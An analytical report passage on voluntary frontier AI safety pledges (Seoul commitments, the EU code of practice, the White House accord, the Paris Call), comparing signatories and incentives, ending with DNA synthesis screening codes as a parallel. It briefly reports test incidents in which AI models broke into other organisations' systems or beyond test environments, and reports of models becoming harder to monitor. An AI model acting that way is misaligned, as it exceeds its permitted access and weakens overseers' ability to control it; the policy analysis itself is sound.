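The India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 was the next chance to bring the two groups together. Thirteen developers signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments there, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). They promised to improve understanding of how people use AI in order to inform policy on jobs and other matters, and to test models in more languages and settings. The Indian signatories included Sarvam and Soket, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'* (2026).

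Neither promise deals with risk thresholds or stopping development, so the agreement neither extended nor replaced the Seoul commitments. Testing in more languages can still improve safety, because a model may refuse a dangerous request in English and answer it in Hindi. But companies that had missed the Paris deadline could sign in New Delhi without meeting the earlier requirements. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the summits' focus shifted from existential risk at Bletchley to the practical effects of AI in New Delhi.

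At the same time, governments were forming more exclusive groups. At the summit, India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on semiconductor supply chains that aims to counter Chinese AI efforts.

### Whether the Seoul pledge is still one agreement

All sixteen original signatories were still on METR's list in December 2025. Loose terms are probably the main reason. Suppose a company loses 3 units a year by writing and following a framework, 2 in reputation by publicly withdrawing from the pledge, and 0.5 by quietly ignoring it. The company then does best by remaining a signatory and publishing nothing.

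A small penalty would not change this. If the hosts imposed a penalty of 1 for a missing framework, the company would lose 1.5 by ignoring the pledge, still less than by withdrawing. If the penalty were 2, it would lose 2.5 by ignoring the pledge, so it would withdraw. It would publish a framework only if ignoring the pledge and withdrawing would each lose it more than 3.

Nobody has tried a stricter version of the Seoul pledge, so the evidence for this explanation is indirect, but the governments' own statements fit it. At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, but China did not join them, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. In New Delhi, 86 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed a declaration that Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure,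 trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) describes as having no concrete commitments.

The pledge had some value despite its loose terms. The number of published frameworks rose from three to twelve around the deadline, although no company faced a fine. A stricter text might have produced better frameworks from fewer companies, and it is hard to know whether Naver or G42 would still have taken part.

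The Seoul commitments remain a single agreement in the sense that no group of signatories has written competing terms. But the list of twenty signatories is a misleading guide to what companies do. Eight had not carried out the central duty by the end of 2025, so for safety purposes they were much like companies that had never signed. They may even do more harm than open holdouts if customers or governments treat a signature as proof of good practice. Still, signing gives critics a promise to hold them to. METR can list Mistral's framework as missing because Mistral promised to publish one, whereas DeepSeek made no such promise.

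## The European code of practice: partial signing and refusal

Unlike the Seoul commitments, the European Union's voluntary code of practice has a law behind it, which companies must obey whether or not they sign the code. That law, the AI Act, has since 2 August 2025 imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. Most of the largest Western developers signed the whole code, xAI signed one chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

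### Three chapters

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics and other interested parties, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, published the code on 10 July 2025.

The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers of general-purpose models. Under the transparency chapter, a company documents each model and gives the relevant documentation to businesses that build on it, generally within 14 days of a request, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act Code Of Practice*. Under the copyright chapter, it adopts a policy for following EU copyright law, respects rights holders' opt-outs, and gives them a way to complain.

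The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is one of these if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The company must write a safety framework, identify the severe risks its model could pose and work out how they might arise.

The chapter can be very specific. One commitment requires a company to decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture", according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026).

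### What a company gains by signing

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* promises signatories less administrative work and more legal certainty. Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, to help apply the code consistently. Companies that haven't signed have less influence over how the AI Office interprets the code.

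The EU AI Act lets companies rely on a code to show that they comply, but it reserves a formal presumption of compliance for official European standards. A signatory can therefore follow the code and still break the law. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* overstates the benefit of signing by describing it as a presumption of compliance.

In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that a company outside the code compare its measures with the code's. It also warns that the AI Office may ask such a company for more information, because the office will know less about how the company works. If the Commission fines a company, the Act requires it to take into account any promises the company made under a code.

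Suppose the Act's duties cost a company 10 a year whether or not it signs the code. A company that signs spends another 2 on following the code's extra detail, while one that refuses spends another 5 on proving its compliance in its own way and answering more questions. Signing then costs 12 and refusing costs 15. Without the Act, signing would still cost 12 but refusing would cost nothing, so free-riding would be much more tempting.

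The backstop also limits how much the code can demand, because a company would do better not to sign if the code's extra detail cost it more than 5. If the AI Office rarely checked companies that hadn't signed, their extra cost might fall from 5 to 1, and refusing would be cheaper than signing. The law therefore supports the code only as long as the AI Office checks those companies.

### The signatories

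In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code:

- Eight had also signed the Seoul commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.
- Thirteen had not: AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER.

xAI, another Seoul signatory, appears separately because it signed only the safety and security chapter. The list includes every member of the Frontier Model Forum except Meta. Eleven of the twenty Seoul signatories are missing altogether, although some of them may not offer a general-purpose model in Europe.

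Mistral missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a safety framework, but it could still meet the terms of the European code. Signatories to the code give their frameworks to the AI Office and need not publish them in full.

The largest companies decided quickly whether to sign. A day after the code was published, Meta, Google and OpenAI were all undecided, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*. OpenAI soon said it would sign, and Meta refused on 18 July. Google and Anthropic had not yet stated a position by then, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*, but both later signed.

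OpenAI's decision may have influenced Google and Anthropic, but all the companies faced the same deadline, because the Commission had announced that it would list the signatories on 1 August, a day before the legal duties took effect. Companies could also sign the code without supporting the law. Mistral signed even though it had asked the EU to delay the Act by two years.

No large developer appears to have changed its position since. The first list had 26 companies, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025), so the total has fallen by five. The seven signatories that Euronews named, including Google and Microsoft, are all still on the list. It is unclear whether the missing companies withdrew or the Commission removed them because the code did not concern them.

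### xAI and the separate chapters

When xAI signed the safety chapter in July 2025, it said it supported AI safety but considered the copyright provisions an overreach. It must still meet the Act's duties on transparency and copyright, and show by other adequate means that it does.

Letting companies sign chapters separately can bring in a company that would reject the whole code. Suppose a company faces these costs:

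| Chapters | Extra work under the code | Cost of proving compliance another way | Gain from signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Transparency and copyright | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| All three | 7 | 6 | −1 |

The company would stay out if it had to accept all three chapters or none. If it can sign chapters separately, it signs the first and gains 2.

The drawback of partial signing is that some companies skip chapters they would have accepted as part of the whole code. Suppose another company gains 5 from the safety chapter and loses 3 on the transparency and copyright chapters combined. It would sign an indivisible code, because it would still gain 2 overall, but given the choice it signs only the safety chapter.

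So far, xAI is the only partial signatory on the Commission's list, but its case shows why "signed the code" is an unreliable description. xAI has accepted the same safety chapter as Anthropic and OpenAI but, like Meta, has not accepted the copyright chapter. A count of signatories to the safety chapter alone also includes small companies that have no model advanced enough for the chapter to apply.

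### Meta's refusal

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went far beyond the scope of the Act, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won’t Sign EU’s AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). City AM's *Meta* reported that he also warned it would hold back the most advanced models in Europe and stunt European companies that wanted to build on them.

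The complaint about uncertainty has some basis. The Commission's own report on risk responsibilities, published 15 months after the code, tries to settle how companies should interpret just one commitment. A company that signs knows which text the AI Office will use, but may not know exactly what it requires. Meta, which refused to sign, still faces uncertainty because it has to interpret the Act's broader wording and persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

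Kaplan's claim about scope is harder to judge. The Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code spells out how, down to the division of jobs inside a company. Meta can say this detail adds to the law, while the Commission can call it an explanation of what the law already requires. Either way, Meta may reach the same level of safety by other means, so the code is less of a burden on companies that reject it.

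The Commission kept to its timetable for the Act despite Meta's refusal to sign the code, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct*. UGGC Avocats notes that the Commission announced stricter controls for companies that did not sign. Meta had still not signed a year later, just before enforcement began, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

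Meta refused to sign the code, but it had already signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework, so it was not rejecting safety promises in general. It has not organised a competing European code, so it is a holdout rather than the leader of a rival group.

### Where the Chinese developers stand

No Chinese developer is on the Commission's list, not even the three that signed in Seoul. Their reasons may differ from Meta's. They may earn little in Europe, or see less value in a taskforce chaired by a European regulator because their own government's rules matter more to them.

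Companies that haven't signed the code still have to follow the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU. The AI Office added 38 people to monitor companies including DeepSeek and OpenAI, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026). Publishing a model under an open licence can exempt a company from some documentation duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

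Enforcement could still be weaker in practice against such companies. The threat of losing the European market means little to a developer that earns almost nothing there, and an order to withdraw an open model would not remove copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand technical documents, evaluate models, order corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's availability in the EU. Enforcement starts in August 2027 for models released before 2 August 2025.

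The maximum fine for a model provider is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. If ignoring the rules saved such a company €30 million, it would expect to gain financially as long as it put the chance of the maximum fine below 5%. The size of the fine therefore matters less than whether companies expect the Commission to impose it.

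The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes them as legally binding, although the AI Office titled them "Simple request for information". Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies have to answer, but that the Commission must send a second request before it can fine them for not answering.

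One set of requests went to some developers of the most advanced models and covered how they keep people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Only 21 companies have signed the copyright chapter, so at least ten of the companies in this second group have not.

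In the autumn, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

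These cases exposed a dispute about what the law covers. The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reported that four members of the European Parliament argue the rules do not apply to research, testing or development. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU market. If the lawmakers are right, the legal backstop does not cover the stage when these incidents happened.

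The AI Office also has only about 125 employees for all its work. An open letter that Uuk summarises warns that the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Enforcement is also politically risky, since most of the leading developers are American and President Trump has threatened the EU over its fines on American technology companies. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have fined a model provider under the Act.

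### Whether signing has made a difference

There is little public evidence that the AI Office treats signatories better. The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, told Euractiv that some providers had received no safety request because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. Signatories meet the AI Office in the taskforce, so this could favour them, but Virkkunen did not say signing was the reason. The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether Meta had to answer more questions than Google.

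OpenAI and Anthropic drew the most public scrutiny even though both had signed the whole code, which shows that signing does not protect a company from questions once something has gone wrong. The scrutiny is not evidence that their signatures were worthless, because the incidents would have attracted attention anyway.

The code may also affect companies that have not signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, says the requests show that the AI Office expects companies either to sign the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If the AI Office holds to this, Meta will have to explain its practices in terms of a code it rejected. Signing and refusing would then differ less in practice than the list of signatories suggests.

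Eight of the full signatories had also signed in Seoul, where no law backed the text, so their signatures alone are weak evidence that the law led developers to sign the code. One company's open refusal did not start a wave of departures among the largest developers, and a company that objected to one part of the code still accepted another.

It is too early to tell whether signing improves a company's safety work or whether refusing puts it at a real disadvantage. Chloé Touzet of the research group SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the pattern for years. The six months end in early February 2027. If the AI Office has not examined Meta more closely than the signatories by then, other developers will have less reason to stay in the code when its requirements next become more demanding.

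## The White House accord and the Paris Call of autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 the American and French presidents each hosted a safety agreement that, unlike the European code, has no law behind it. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and ten signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November.

### Four layers of control

"Super intelligence" is President Trump's new official term for artificial intelligence, so the accord covers models that exist today. It has four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

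- **Internal controls** monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** assesses the controls independently.
- **An independent board committee** receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

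The concern about hacking was topical, because Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing such incidents.

The signatories promised to establish the layers, writing that "each of our companies are committed to doing this" in a passage that appears in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine summarises the layers as things that companies "should" establish, which on its own would be a recommendation. The signatories promised "robust" controls, but that word leaves each company to decide how strong its controls must be.

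The accord set no penalties or deadline. Trump called it "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", the Hindustan Times reported. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, said that "self-regulation efforts by big tech have been a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). John Thune, the Republican leader of the Senate, said Congress would eventually need to legislate on AI safety, according to Asianet Newsable's *Mag 7 Voices*.

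All six signatories had already agreed to internal and external red-teaming in the Seoul commitments, so outside testing was not a new promise. The accord's main additions are the audit of a company's controls and the role of the board. If a red team finds that a model can break into a server, an auditor of controls would ask whether the company's monitoring would detect the break-in, who would receive the alert, and how quickly they could stop the model.

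### A text that Meta drafted

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was reportedly the accord's chief architect. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) summarises reports by Semafor and Politico, which relied on unnamed sources. The idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the companies signed. Huang gathered support among the guests, and administration officials helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment.

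Zuckerberg and Huang had opposed the earlier plan for a public-private body to oversee frontier AI. Under the accord, their companies accept outside audits, but each chooses its own auditor and no outside body gains power over them. Meta had also refused to sign the European code, which independent experts wrote. Companies are more likely to join an agreement if they wrote its terms, but they are also likely to write terms they can easily meet.

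Zuckerberg described the result as "an accord that the whole industry could come to". Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch but did not sign. Neither company appears to have given a reason. Executives from AMD and Palantir also attended without signing, but their companies don't build leading general-purpose models. Microsoft and Amazon do develop their own models and belong to the Frontier Model Forum. Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later, so it probably didn't object to voluntary safety pledges in general.

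The accord is little evidence of whether one company's signature leads others to sign, because all six companies signed at the same event. No other company seems to have joined them since. When the White House met the signatories on 3 December, CNA listed the same group, except that it named SpaceX instead of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX.

### The December milestones

The meeting on 3 December set the accord's first deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. It should also announce how it will introduce controls that monitor its models' alignment and keep them from accessing other systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance with the accord.

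These dates made the agreement more demanding without putting any signatory at a disadvantage to the others. Outsiders can check some of the results, such as whether a company has announced its process by the end of December. The minimum standards will be harder to judge because they are internal.

CNA's account mentions no date for the first audit, no duty to publish its findings and no consequence for missing a milestone. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with an auditor who has not yet examined anything. OpenAI and Anthropic have even less left to do, because outside evaluators were already working inside both companies by the end of November.

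A board committee's value depends on who controls the board. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes and can replace the directors, so a committee there can warn him but will struggle to overrule him.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days on the opportunities and risks of AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The deadline is 1 February 2027, the day after the last milestone, so the government may have a reason to look at how the companies did. The signatories wrote that it may eventually make sense to turn the accord's measures into law.

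### When a broken promise is deception

The accord has no penalties of its own, but American consumer law may supply one. The Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's usual test, a company deceives customers if it makes a claim likely to mislead reasonable people about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

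Suppose a lab tells hospitals that an independent auditor checks its safety controls, but the lab has never hired one. A hospital might choose the lab's model partly because of that claim. The FTC could then bring a case even though no law required the audit.

In 2011 the FTC accused Meta, then called Facebook, of breaking its promises about users' privacy, and the company settled by accepting an order to change its conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated the order. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so a lab that broke the accord would probably face an order first, and a fine only if it violated that order.

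A lab could argue that a pledge signed at the White House is not a claim made to customers. The signatories made that defence harder by writing that companies should develop AI "in a way that builds trust with customers and the public", according to The Western Journal. The FTC would have a stronger case if the lab had repeated the promise in its sales material.

The December milestones could also help the FTC. It would struggle to prove that a company's controls are not "robust", but could easily establish whether the company hired an auditor by 31 December. The milestone for the board committee is weaker, because a company that misses it can say that it tried.

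It is less certain that the FTC would want to bring such a case. In its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review earlier investigations and orders that might burden innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, which sells an AI writing tool. It did so without a petition from the company, which is uncommon, according to Mondaq's *Emerging Federal AI Strategy*. But that case concerned fake reviews that Rytr's customers might write, and Rytr had not broken a promise.

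The FTC still pursues companies that make false statements about their AI products, according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*. In July 2026, the agency proposed a policy on AI companies that secretly steer their models away from accurate answers. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls the proposal a fairly aggressive use of the FTC's power to act against deception.

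The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He is also a vice chair of the government's Super Intelligence Force, which is considering how existing liability laws apply to AI. He is clearly willing to confront the labs, but a case over the accord would mean announcing that an agreement the president sponsored had failed.

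Legal enforcement can also discourage companies from signing. Suppose a signature is worth 5 to a lab in public trust, and the lab loses 4 by following the terms. It thinks there is a 10% chance that it will accidentally fall short of them and lose another 20 in a legal case. Its expected legal loss is 2, so it is better off not signing. If vaguer terms cut the chance of a case to 2%, the expected legal loss falls to 0.4 and the lab signs. Microsoft and Amazon face no such risk under the accord, because they promised nothing in it.

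### What the Paris signatories promised

On 9 November, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought together about fifty political leaders, executives, researchers and campaigners, some by video. Their text has three main commitments, which the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces in full.

Governments, researchers and developers promise to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks. It would cover misuse, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as well as models that escape human control. The signatories also promise to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which might hold test methods and results.

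On accountability, the signatories commit to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised. The requirements depend on the authority, and a developer in a country whose government has set no standards could comply without changing anything.

Frontier developers also agree to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support testing by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, which leaves them plenty of room to refuse.

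The Paris Call's signatories make a firmer promise to build mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the Paris Call has no rule about when a company must stop. A lab could build a working off switch and keep its promise without ever agreeing on when to use it.

The duty applies only to operations within the developer's control, so companies that publish model weights can sign without having to recall copies from other people's computers. The signatories acknowledge the danger of "abliteration", which alters an open model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They want to address this while preserving the benefits of open models, but don't set out how.

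The third commitment is about early warning. The signatories want to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious cyberattacks and losses of control. They agreed only to explore whether a new cooperation mechanism would help, and have not created an organisation to do this work.

Governments also promised whistleblowers a safe and confidential way to report serious risks, and recognised the need for laws that make clear who is responsible for large-scale harm.

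### Who signed in Paris

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four research and civil-society organisations, including LawZero, which the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio founded.

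The Dutch government's list leaves out Sakana AI and adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All three countries attended the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), so the Dutch list may have counted attendees as signatories. The list is almost certainly wrong about Japan. Japan's chief cabinet secretary said the country had decided not to sign because it did not want to prejudge any particular approach at this stage, according to Elbalad News' *رئيسة وزراء اليابان تدعو إلى تعاون دولي*.

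The United States did not sign either, although its Treasury secretary took part. Four American companies signed, as did the Japanese company Sakana AI. Developers could therefore sign in Paris even if their home government did not, whereas every signatory of China's domestic pledge is Chinese.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. Neither appears to have explained why. Meta may have disliked the references to standards from national authorities, since it had already rejected the European code. That explanation fits Google less well, because Google signed the whole code. The American government's absence does not fully explain either company's decision, since Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the declaration.

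The Paris Call remains open to new signatories, and the Canadian government's page describes the list as "being updated", but no other company appears to have joined by early December. If membership had become much more valuable once OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, some of the remaining companies should have had a reason to follow. Their absence is only weak evidence that the Call has little appeal to others, because one month is a short time for a large company to decide.

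The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration has no means of enforcement, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), which adds that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk. The criticism is fair for the developers' promises, which have no deadlines, penalties or inspector. The Call could still be useful if it leads to a public repository and a standard format for test results, because outsiders could then compare models more easily. The signatories have not said when either will be ready.

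### Whether a company can keep both promises

The accord and the Paris Call cover much of the same ground, but they differ in how much a company must tell anyone outside:

| Subject | White House accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Controls during training and deployment | Continuous risk management and monitoring for new capabilities |
| Outside checks | An auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Independent evaluators test models, where appropriate |
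| Internal oversight | A dedicated team and an independent board committee | Clear responsibilities, adequate resources and independent oversight |
| Shutdown | No specific duty | Mechanisms to stop models within the developer's control |
| Public disclosure | No specific duty | Capabilities, limitations, known risks and non-sensitive test findings |
| Incidents | The company fixes problems that its controls reveal | Companies and governments share timely information |
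| Common standards | The signatories meet regularly to write them | Governments, researchers and developers build them together |
| Whistleblowers | No specific duty | Governments offer confidential channels, and companies protect internal researchers |
| Dates | December 2026 and January 2027 | None |

A company can keep both agreements, because no duty in one prevents it from carrying out a duty in the other. A board committee as described in the White House accord could provide the independent oversight that the Paris signatories want.

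However, meeting one set of terms does not fully satisfy the other. A company could satisfy the accord by hiring an accounting firm to check that its monitoring software works and that staff respond to alerts, but the accountants might never test whether the model can help someone build a weapon. A specialist in biological risks could run that test for the Paris Call without looking at the company's controls. One team could do both jobs if its contract covered them.

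The greater risk is that the two groups write different standards. The accord's signatories plan to develop theirs among themselves, while the Paris signatories want to involve governments and researchers. If one group required a test with the model's safeguards on and the other required the same test with them off, a developer would have to run it twice.

Two institutions could prevent this. The Paris signatories intend to build on existing frameworks and work with an international network of government testing bodies that the United States and Japan helped found in 2024. The network's methods could therefore reach companies whose governments stayed out of the Call. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could also write one test for both groups.

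### Overlapping lists

The autumn agreements joined several older ones, so a developer's position is easier to see across all of them. The table shows the main developers in early December 2026, with the Frontier Model Forum's membership as of June:

| Developer | White House accord | Paris Call | Planned standards authority | European code | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
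| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Planning it | Whole code | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Planning it | Whole code | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | No | Planning it | Whole code | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | No | Yes | No | Whole code | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | No | No | Refused | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | No | No | No | Whole code | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | Safety chapter | Yes | No |
| Nvidia | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No |
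| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Whole code | Yes | No |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No | Whole code | Yes | No |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | No | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Of the fourteen companies that signed the accord or the Paris Call, only OpenAI and Anthropic signed both. Four signed only the accord, and eight signed only the Call. The overlap was much larger between the White House commitments of 2023 and the original Seoul list, where nine of twenty-three companies signed both.

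Comparing the complete lists of signatories gives a different pattern for each pair of agreements:

| Agreements A and B | In A alone | In both | In B alone | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accord and Paris Call | 4 | 2 | 8 | Overlapping groups with a common core |
| Accord and Seoul commitments | 0 | 6 | 14 | Nested groups |
| Accord and whole European code | 3 | 3 | 18 | Overlapping groups with a common core |
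| Paris Call and whole European code | 3 | 7 | 14 | Overlapping groups with a common core |
| Accord and Chinese commitments | 6 | 0 | 22 | Disjoint blocs |

The accord and the Paris Call form a soft split over outside checks. Each has signatories that the other lacks, and an audit that meets the accord's terms may not include the model tests that the Paris signatories want. But a company could satisfy both with some extra work, and two of the leading developers have a direct interest in using one evaluation for both.

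The Paris group is closer to European regulation. Seven of its ten companies signed the whole European code, compared with three of the accord's six. But Google signed only the accord and still accepts the whole code, and xAI accepts the code's safety chapter, so the split is not simply between supporters and opponents of regulation.

Some companies on opposite sides of the split can also still share safety warnings. Google and Meta signed only the accord, and Microsoft signed only the Call, but all three belong to the Frontier Model Forum and are part of its agreement on sharing safety information. Amazon signed neither text but can still receive the same warnings. xAI, Nvidia, Mistral and Cohere are not part of the agreement.

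The clearest division is with China. No Chinese developer signed the accord or the Paris Call, and no company in either group signed the Chinese commitments. Of the agreements in the membership table, only the Seoul commitments include Chinese companies.

Companies with identical memberships can behave differently. OpenAI and Anthropic have the same entry in every column, but METR has broader access at Anthropic than Apollo has at OpenAI. Meta has disclosed an incident in which its model reached beyond a test environment, even though it did not sign the Paris Call's commitment to share such information.

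## Two older industries with rival safety codes

Makers of synthetic DNA split over rival safety codes in 2009, as did companies buying clothes from Bangladesh in 2013. The rival codes in each industry covered many of the same topics, as with the White House accord and the Paris Call. Enough time has passed to see which agreements lasted and whether competition between them raised or lowered their standards.

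### Screening orders for DNA

A gene synthesis company builds DNA to order from a sequence of chemical letters that the customer sends. Most customers want the DNA for research or new medicines, but someone could order part of a dangerous virus. In 2006 a Guardian reporter used an invented company name to order a 78-letter piece of smallpox DNA to a house in London, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The full smallpox genome has about 185,000 letters, so the piece was harmless, but the story showed that many suppliers did not check their orders.

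Companies that did check DNA orders usually worked in two steps. First, software compared the order with the genes of known microbes. If it found a close match to a dangerous one, a biologist decided whether the match mattered, and the company checked who the customer was and why they wanted the DNA. Companies needed a biologist because harmless and harmful microbes share many ordinary genes, which set off false alarms.

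Seven companies formed a consortium in 2006 to make these checks more consistent, and worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders. The consortium relied on volunteers and gradually became inactive, according to *Double-Edged DNA* in Issues in Science and Technology. In April 2007 five German companies started another group, the International Association Synthetic Biology (IASB). The founders were ATG:biosynthetics, Biomax Informatics, Entelechon, febit and Sloning BioTechnology. They agreed not to compete on biosecurity and began drafting a code of conduct to which any company could contribute.

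### Automated lists against expert review

In mid-2009 the two largest gene makers, DNA2.0 in California and GeneArt in Germany, proposed a cheaper way to screen orders. Software would check each order against a list of dangerous sequences, which the companies would update frequently, and no biologist would review the matches.

Reviewing a difficult order could take a biologist up to two hours. At $100 an hour, the review would add $200, or 2% of the price of an average industry order of about $10,000. But the price of synthetic DNA was falling, and if the same order sold for $1,000, the review would take 20% of the price. Most orders needed no such review, so the average cost was much lower, but a company could avoid it by using only software.

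A fixed list misses anything nobody has added yet. In July 2009 a Japanese government laboratory ordered almost a third of the genome of the Lujo virus, which scientists had discovered less than a year earlier. The supplier, Blue Heron Biotechnology, reviewed the order and decided it was legitimate. If the supplier had relied on a year-old list, the order would have gone through without review, whoever had placed it.

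DNA2.0 and GeneArt dropped the proposal by September. Critics had pointed out that it was less capable than the screening many companies already did, so adopting it would have lowered the industry's standard. The journal Nature was also covering the dispute as a "standards war", which made it hard to do that quietly.

The two companies still did not join the IASB's code. They held secret meetings with other large suppliers while the IASB finished its text at an open workshop in Massachusetts on 3 November. The final code required "a molecular biologist or similar subject matter expert" to assess each match, according to Lok's *Gene-makers put forward security standards*. If the expert confirmed a risk, the supplier could fill the order only for a legitimate customer with a benevolent research purpose, as Bionity's *IASB Finalizes Code of Conduct for Gene Synthesis* explains.

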